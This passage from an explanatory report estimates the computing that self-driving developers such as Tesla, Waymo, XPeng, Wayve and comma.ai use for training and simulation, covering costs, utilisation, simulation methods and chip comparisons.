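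Even at a twentieth of its peak speed, such an installation could do 10²² FLOP in under half an hour. That is roughly the work reported for Waymo's perception-scaling experiments, so the size of those experiments is weak evidence of how much computing Waymo can use. The size of an installation doesn't indicate the size of Waymo's cluster either, because Vahdat doesn't mention Waymo, and Waymo has to share Google's chips with Gemini and outside customers.

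### XPeng, Wayve and comma.ai

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, said in April 2025 that it had a cluster of 10,000 chips with 10 exaflops of computing power. That is about one petaflops per chip, close to the H100's 16-bit rating, but XPeng didn't name the chip or the number format. It was using the cluster to develop a 72-billion-parameter model that it planned to distil for its cars and also use in robots. XPeng said that the cluster's utilisation was above 90 per cent and that a full cycle, from training in the cloud to new software in the car, took five days on average.

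Wayve rents its computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It hasn't published a total, but its researchers have described single training jobs. GAIA-1, a 2023 model that generates driving video, learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London. Its three parts took about 37,600 GPU-hours on A100s:

- image tokeniser: 32 GPUs for 4 days
- model that predicts the next tokens: 64 GPUs for 15 days
- decoder that turns tokens into video: 32 GPUs for 15 days

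At the €2 per A100-hour assumed earlier, that is about €75,000. It excludes failed attempts and the storage of the recordings.

comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance device mentioned earlier, runs a much smaller cluster in its own office in San Diego. The cluster has 600 GPUs in 75 machines that the company's staff built, has about four petabytes of solid-state storage, and draws up to 450 kilowatts. A few engineers and technicians maintain it. Fans cool the machines with outside air, which works in San Diego's mild climate. The main store of driving data has no backup because the company doesn't consider any single recording critical.

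comma.ai has plenty of recordings despite its limited hardware. Its customers' devices record nearly a million minutes of driving a day, or about 16,700 hours, so in five days they record as many hours as NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo 1.5. But comma.ai has to run its driving model on a device with about 10 watts available for computing.

| Developer | Date | Disclosed size | Chips | Only for driving? |
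|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Q3 2026 | over 225 MW | H100 and H200 planned for Cortex 1 | no, also robots |
| Waymo | – | – | Google TPUs | – |
| XPeng | April 2025 | 10,000 chips, 10 exaflops | – | no, also robots |
| Wayve | – | – | rented; A100s for GAIA-1 | – |
| comma.ai | early 2026 | 600 GPUs, 450 kW | GPUs in self-built machines | yes |

### Installed, switched on and busy

The sizes in the table measure different things. Tesla's April figure for Cortex 2 included machines it had yet to install, and Tesla warns in its quarterly reports that installed capacity isn't the same as the current production rate. Developers may also leave out capacity they rent elsewhere.

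"Use rate" is just as ambiguous. In June 2025 Musk said that Cortex was running at full capacity, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD Cortex AI supercluster is running at full capacity* (2025). He could have meant that every machine was switched on or that every machine had a job. XPeng's 90 per cent probably refers to the share of chips with a job. For the TPU 8t, Google aims for 97 per cent "goodput", the share of time spent on useful work rather than lost to failures, stalls and restarts.

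None of these figures measures the share of peak speed that the chips reach. If jobs occupy 90 per cent of the chips and each chip reaches 20 per cent of its peak, the cluster runs at 18 per cent of its rated speed. Dividing the arithmetic a training run needs by XPeng's 10 exaflops would then underestimate its duration, and the run would take more than five times as long as expected.

Electricity bills give a rough check on cluster use that doesn't depend on definitions. comma.ai paid $540,112 for power in 2025, at more than 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it used at most 1.35 million kilowatt-hours. That is an average of at most 154 kilowatts, about a third of the cluster's present maximum. The cluster may have grown during the year, so it could have used a larger share of the capacity it had at the time.

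### Buying, renting or building chips

Whether a developer should own or rent its machines depends largely on how much of the time they are busy. Suppose an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server, network and building, and lasts four years. With electricity at about $900 a year, owning it costs roughly $11,000 a year. Renting one costs $2.49 an hour, the price used in the cloud calculations.

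| Share of the year in use | Owning | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $11,000 | $4,400 |
| 50% | $11,000 | $10,900 |
| 90% | $11,000 | $19,600 |

At these prices, owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them when they are in use about 50 per cent of the time. A developer with a steady flow of experiments can keep them busier than that, but a team that trains one large model every few months can't. Staff, repairs and storage would raise the threshold, as would a long-term discount on rented machines.

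Real costs can differ widely from this example. comma.ai estimates that it has spent about $5 million on its data centre and would have paid over $25 million for the same work in the cloud. This fivefold saving is more than the example allows even at full use, and probably reflects cheap self-built machines as well as ownership. Large sites can cost far more per chip. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of $48.7 billion for the 670,000 accelerators at SpaceX's Memphis site, or about $73,000 each. At the same cost per megawatt, Cortex's 225 megawatts would cost about $8.5 billion. Tesla expects total capital spending of about $20 billion in 2026, but that includes factories, robots and taxis, so it can't be used to check the Cortex estimate.

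Companies that own their machines also have a reason to fill idle hours. When comma.ai's machines have no training job, its software automatically gives them other work, such as tests and data processing. The company argues that a fixed number of machines leads engineers to make their code faster, whereas in the cloud they can spend more instead.

Renting is the fastest way to expand if the cloud company has machines free. A developer that builds its own site also has to wait for power, cooling and deliveries, and Tesla's 500-megawatt plan shows how long the delays can be. Designing a chip takes longest. Dojo took about five years to reach volume production, and for AI5 the step from finished design to volume production will alone take a year.

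A developer that designs a custom chip also has to recover the design cost. If, for illustration, a design costs $500 million and each chip saves $20,000 compared with a GPU, the developer breaks even after 25,000 chips. Tesla could use that many in Cortex, but comma.ai has only 600 GPUs. Google spreads the cost of TPUs over all its services and cloud customers, so Waymo can use a custom chip without having to buy enough of them to justify the design.

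### What simulation has to compute

The simulations that need the least computing leave out the sensors. The simulator keeps a list of cars, cyclists and lanes, updates it in steps of a tenth of a second and passes it straight to the planner. Waymo's scaling study tested its planning models this way. This method can't show whether the perception network would have missed a cyclist.

Replaying a log tests perception too, because the software processes the original recordings. The cluster has to run every network in the car's software on every frame and read the data fast enough to keep up. NVIDIA's open dataset takes up 78 gigabytes per hour of driving. At that rate, replaying 10,000 hours of driving in a ten-hour night means reading about 22 gigabytes per second.

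Replaying a recorded drive stops being valid when the new software steers differently from the recorded car, because the recording shows the street only from where that car was. The simulator then has to generate new sensor data. It can reconstruct the recorded street in three dimensions and render it from the new position, or it can use a world model, a network trained to generate what the sensors would pick up next.

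Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates matching camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's path, the street layout, the weather, or the time of day. They can also create scenes that the fleet has rarely recorded, such as a tornado. Long scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow street, take so much computing to generate with the full model that Waymo has a more efficient version for them. The value of a generated scene as a test depends on how accurate the world model is. If it simulates sliding on ice incorrectly, a car's driving software could pass the simulated test and still fail on a real icy road.

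Simulation can also be part of training. comma.ai trains its driving model on simulated drives produced by the newest version of the model, so it learns to correct its own errors. The cluster has to generate these drives while training runs. NVIDIA's scaling team suspected that its model lacked this kind of training.

### Variants, and why releases need so many

Before a release, developers run each scene in many versions, which Waymo calls "fuzzing". For a car turning left across traffic, an engineer might try five speeds for the oncoming car, five distances and four levels of rain, making 100 variants of one recording.

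Rare failures further increase the number of scenes needed. Suppose the old software fails in one scene out of 1,000 and the new software fails 20 per cent less often. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, engineers need about 350,000 independent scenes for each version. At 30 seconds per scene, that is about 2,900 hours of driving per version. Running both versions on the same scenes reduces the number needed, because scenes where both versions pass or both fail cancel out in the comparison.

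### What a simulated mile is

Waymo said in its first safety report, from 2017, that up to 25,000 virtual cars drove as many as eight million miles a day. That is 320 miles per virtual car, or an average of 13 miles per hour around the clock. This is a plausible average for city driving, so the simulation may have run at about real-time speed. By 2026 the company was reporting billions of simulated miles in total.

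These totals mix very different kinds of evidence. A 30-second scene at 30 miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile, so 1,000 variants of it add up to 250 miles, all at one junction. A mile on an empty motorway counts as much as one past a school, and a mile simulated with lists of objects counts as much as one with generated camera images, although the latter can take thousands of times as much computing. Nobody can therefore sensibly add simulated miles to Waymo's driverless road miles or compare the two.

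Simulated miles help in estimating a cluster's size if the developer also gives the type of simulation. The number of distinct scenes and the share of them that the software failed would be better evidence of safety.

### Re-driving 10,000 hours overnight

The number of GPUs follows from a short formula:

GPUs = hours of driving × variants × GPU-seconds per second of driving ÷ hours available

Based on the bench-test timings, the driving model LTF needs 0.69 GPU-seconds for each second of driving and the optimised Alpamayo 1.5 needs 1.51, if each makes ten plans a second. For closed-loop tests, the table adds the time to produce images for four cameras at ten frames per second. This is assumed to be 10 milliseconds for each image rendered from a reconstructed street, or one second for each image generated with a world model. The calculations use a ten-hour night and eight GPUs per machine.

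| Simulation | GPU-seconds per second of driving | Machines for 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with LTF | 0.69 | 87 |
| Replay with Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.51 | 189 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with rendered images | 1.91 | 239 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with generated images | 41.5 | about 5,200 |

The source of the images affects the number of machines far more than the driving model does. Testing 20 variants of 500 hours takes as many machines as driving 10,000 hours once, so a developer could use the compute-heavy world model only for a few hundred difficult hours and replay the rest. Testing one variant of 200 hours with generated images takes 104 machines.

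The figures for the driving models are probably too high for a well-run cluster, because the timings come from desktop and workstation GPUs that handled one scene at a time, and a simulator can batch many scenes. Planning five times a second instead of ten would halve the driving model's work, but the simulated car would behave differently from the one on the road.

The steps of a closed-loop test have to run in order, because each one depends on the model's output from the previous step. At 151 milliseconds per plan, a 30-second scene takes at least 45 seconds, and a continuous ten-hour drive would take 15 hours, however large the cluster. Developers therefore cut long drives into short scenes and run them in parallel.

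### A car chip beside a data-centre chip

The table compares two chips for cars or robots with the B200, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The AI4 figures come from Patel and Kostovic. The operation counts are for eight-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros.

| | Tesla AI4, one chip | NVIDIA Thor, robot module | NVIDIA B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 122 trillion | 517 trillion | about 4,500 trillion |
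| Memory | 16 GB | 128 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 224 GB/s | 273 GB/s | about 8,000 GB/s |
| Power | up to 80 W | up to 130 W | 1,000 W |
| Price | – | $2,999 in bulk (2025) | $30,000–40,000 (2024 estimate) |

The 80 watts for AI4 are half of the 160 watts on the computer's label, a figure that also covers the entertainment system. The B200's price is an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Memory has become more expensive since both prices were published.

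The B200 does about 37 times as many operations per second as one AI4 chip and moves 36 times as many bytes, so the two have nearly the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Thor has a higher ratio. It costs about a tenth as much as a B200 but has only a thirtieth of the bandwidth, so it is an expensive way to run models that write text.

By these ratings, the car chips are less energy-efficient than the B200, which does 4.5 trillion operations per joule, compared with 4.0 trillion for Thor and 1.5 trillion for AI4. The car chips draw less power mainly because they do fewer operations per second.

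The table omits the connections between chips, which matter more for training than any difference it shows. A B200 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at hundreds of gigabytes per second, while a car computer needs no such link to other cars.

### One car, three million cars and a cluster

Tesla delivered about three million cars between January 2025 and September 2026, according to its quarterly figures. If each has two AI4 chips, these cars together appear to have more computing power than Cortex.

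| | One car | Three million cars | Cortex, as listed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations per second | 243 trillion | 730 billion billion | 455 billion billion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 PB | 18 PB |
| Power | 160 W | 480 MW | about 205 MW |
| Connection of each car or GPU | 50 Mbit/s | 50 Mbit/s | 400 Gbit/s |

The operations and memory figures for Cortex assume 230,000 H100s, and its power figure is the total Tesla reported for the following quarter. The connection speeds are typical of a good home or mobile upload and of an H100 cluster.

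The fleet's total computing power is 1.6 times the cluster's, but it can't be used for training. Training a ten-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 160 gigabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results, and a car has 32. In the cluster, two or more neighbouring GPUs can share the model, but home internet connections are too slow for cars to do the same.

Suppose the cars had enough memory anyway. After each batch, every car would have to send its gradients, which take up 20 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers:

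- car: 160 gigabits ÷ 50 megabits per second = 3,200 seconds, or 53 minutes
- GPU in the cluster: 160 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 0.4 seconds

Over a training run of 100,000 batches, uploading updates from the cars would take ten years, compared with 11 hours to exchange them within the cluster, which can also do much of the exchange while it computes. Some training methods would cut the ten years to weeks by exchanging updates only every few hundred batches, but they wouldn't give a car more memory, and they work less well as the number of participants grows into the thousands.

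Cars would also be unreliable in a cluster, because an owner may unplug one and drive away in the middle of a batch. The other cars would then have to wait or discard its work. AI4's arithmetic units are built for eight-bit inference, while training usually needs more bits per number. Each car also stores only a little of its own recent driving, so it would have to download the training data first.

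Customers' cars can still help to choose the training data. Tesla could run a new model in the background of a customer's car and compare its plan with what the driver does. The car already has the camera images, so the model only has to fit in the car's memory, and the car can report a disagreement in a few kilobytes. Recordings of the disagreements then go to the cluster for training.
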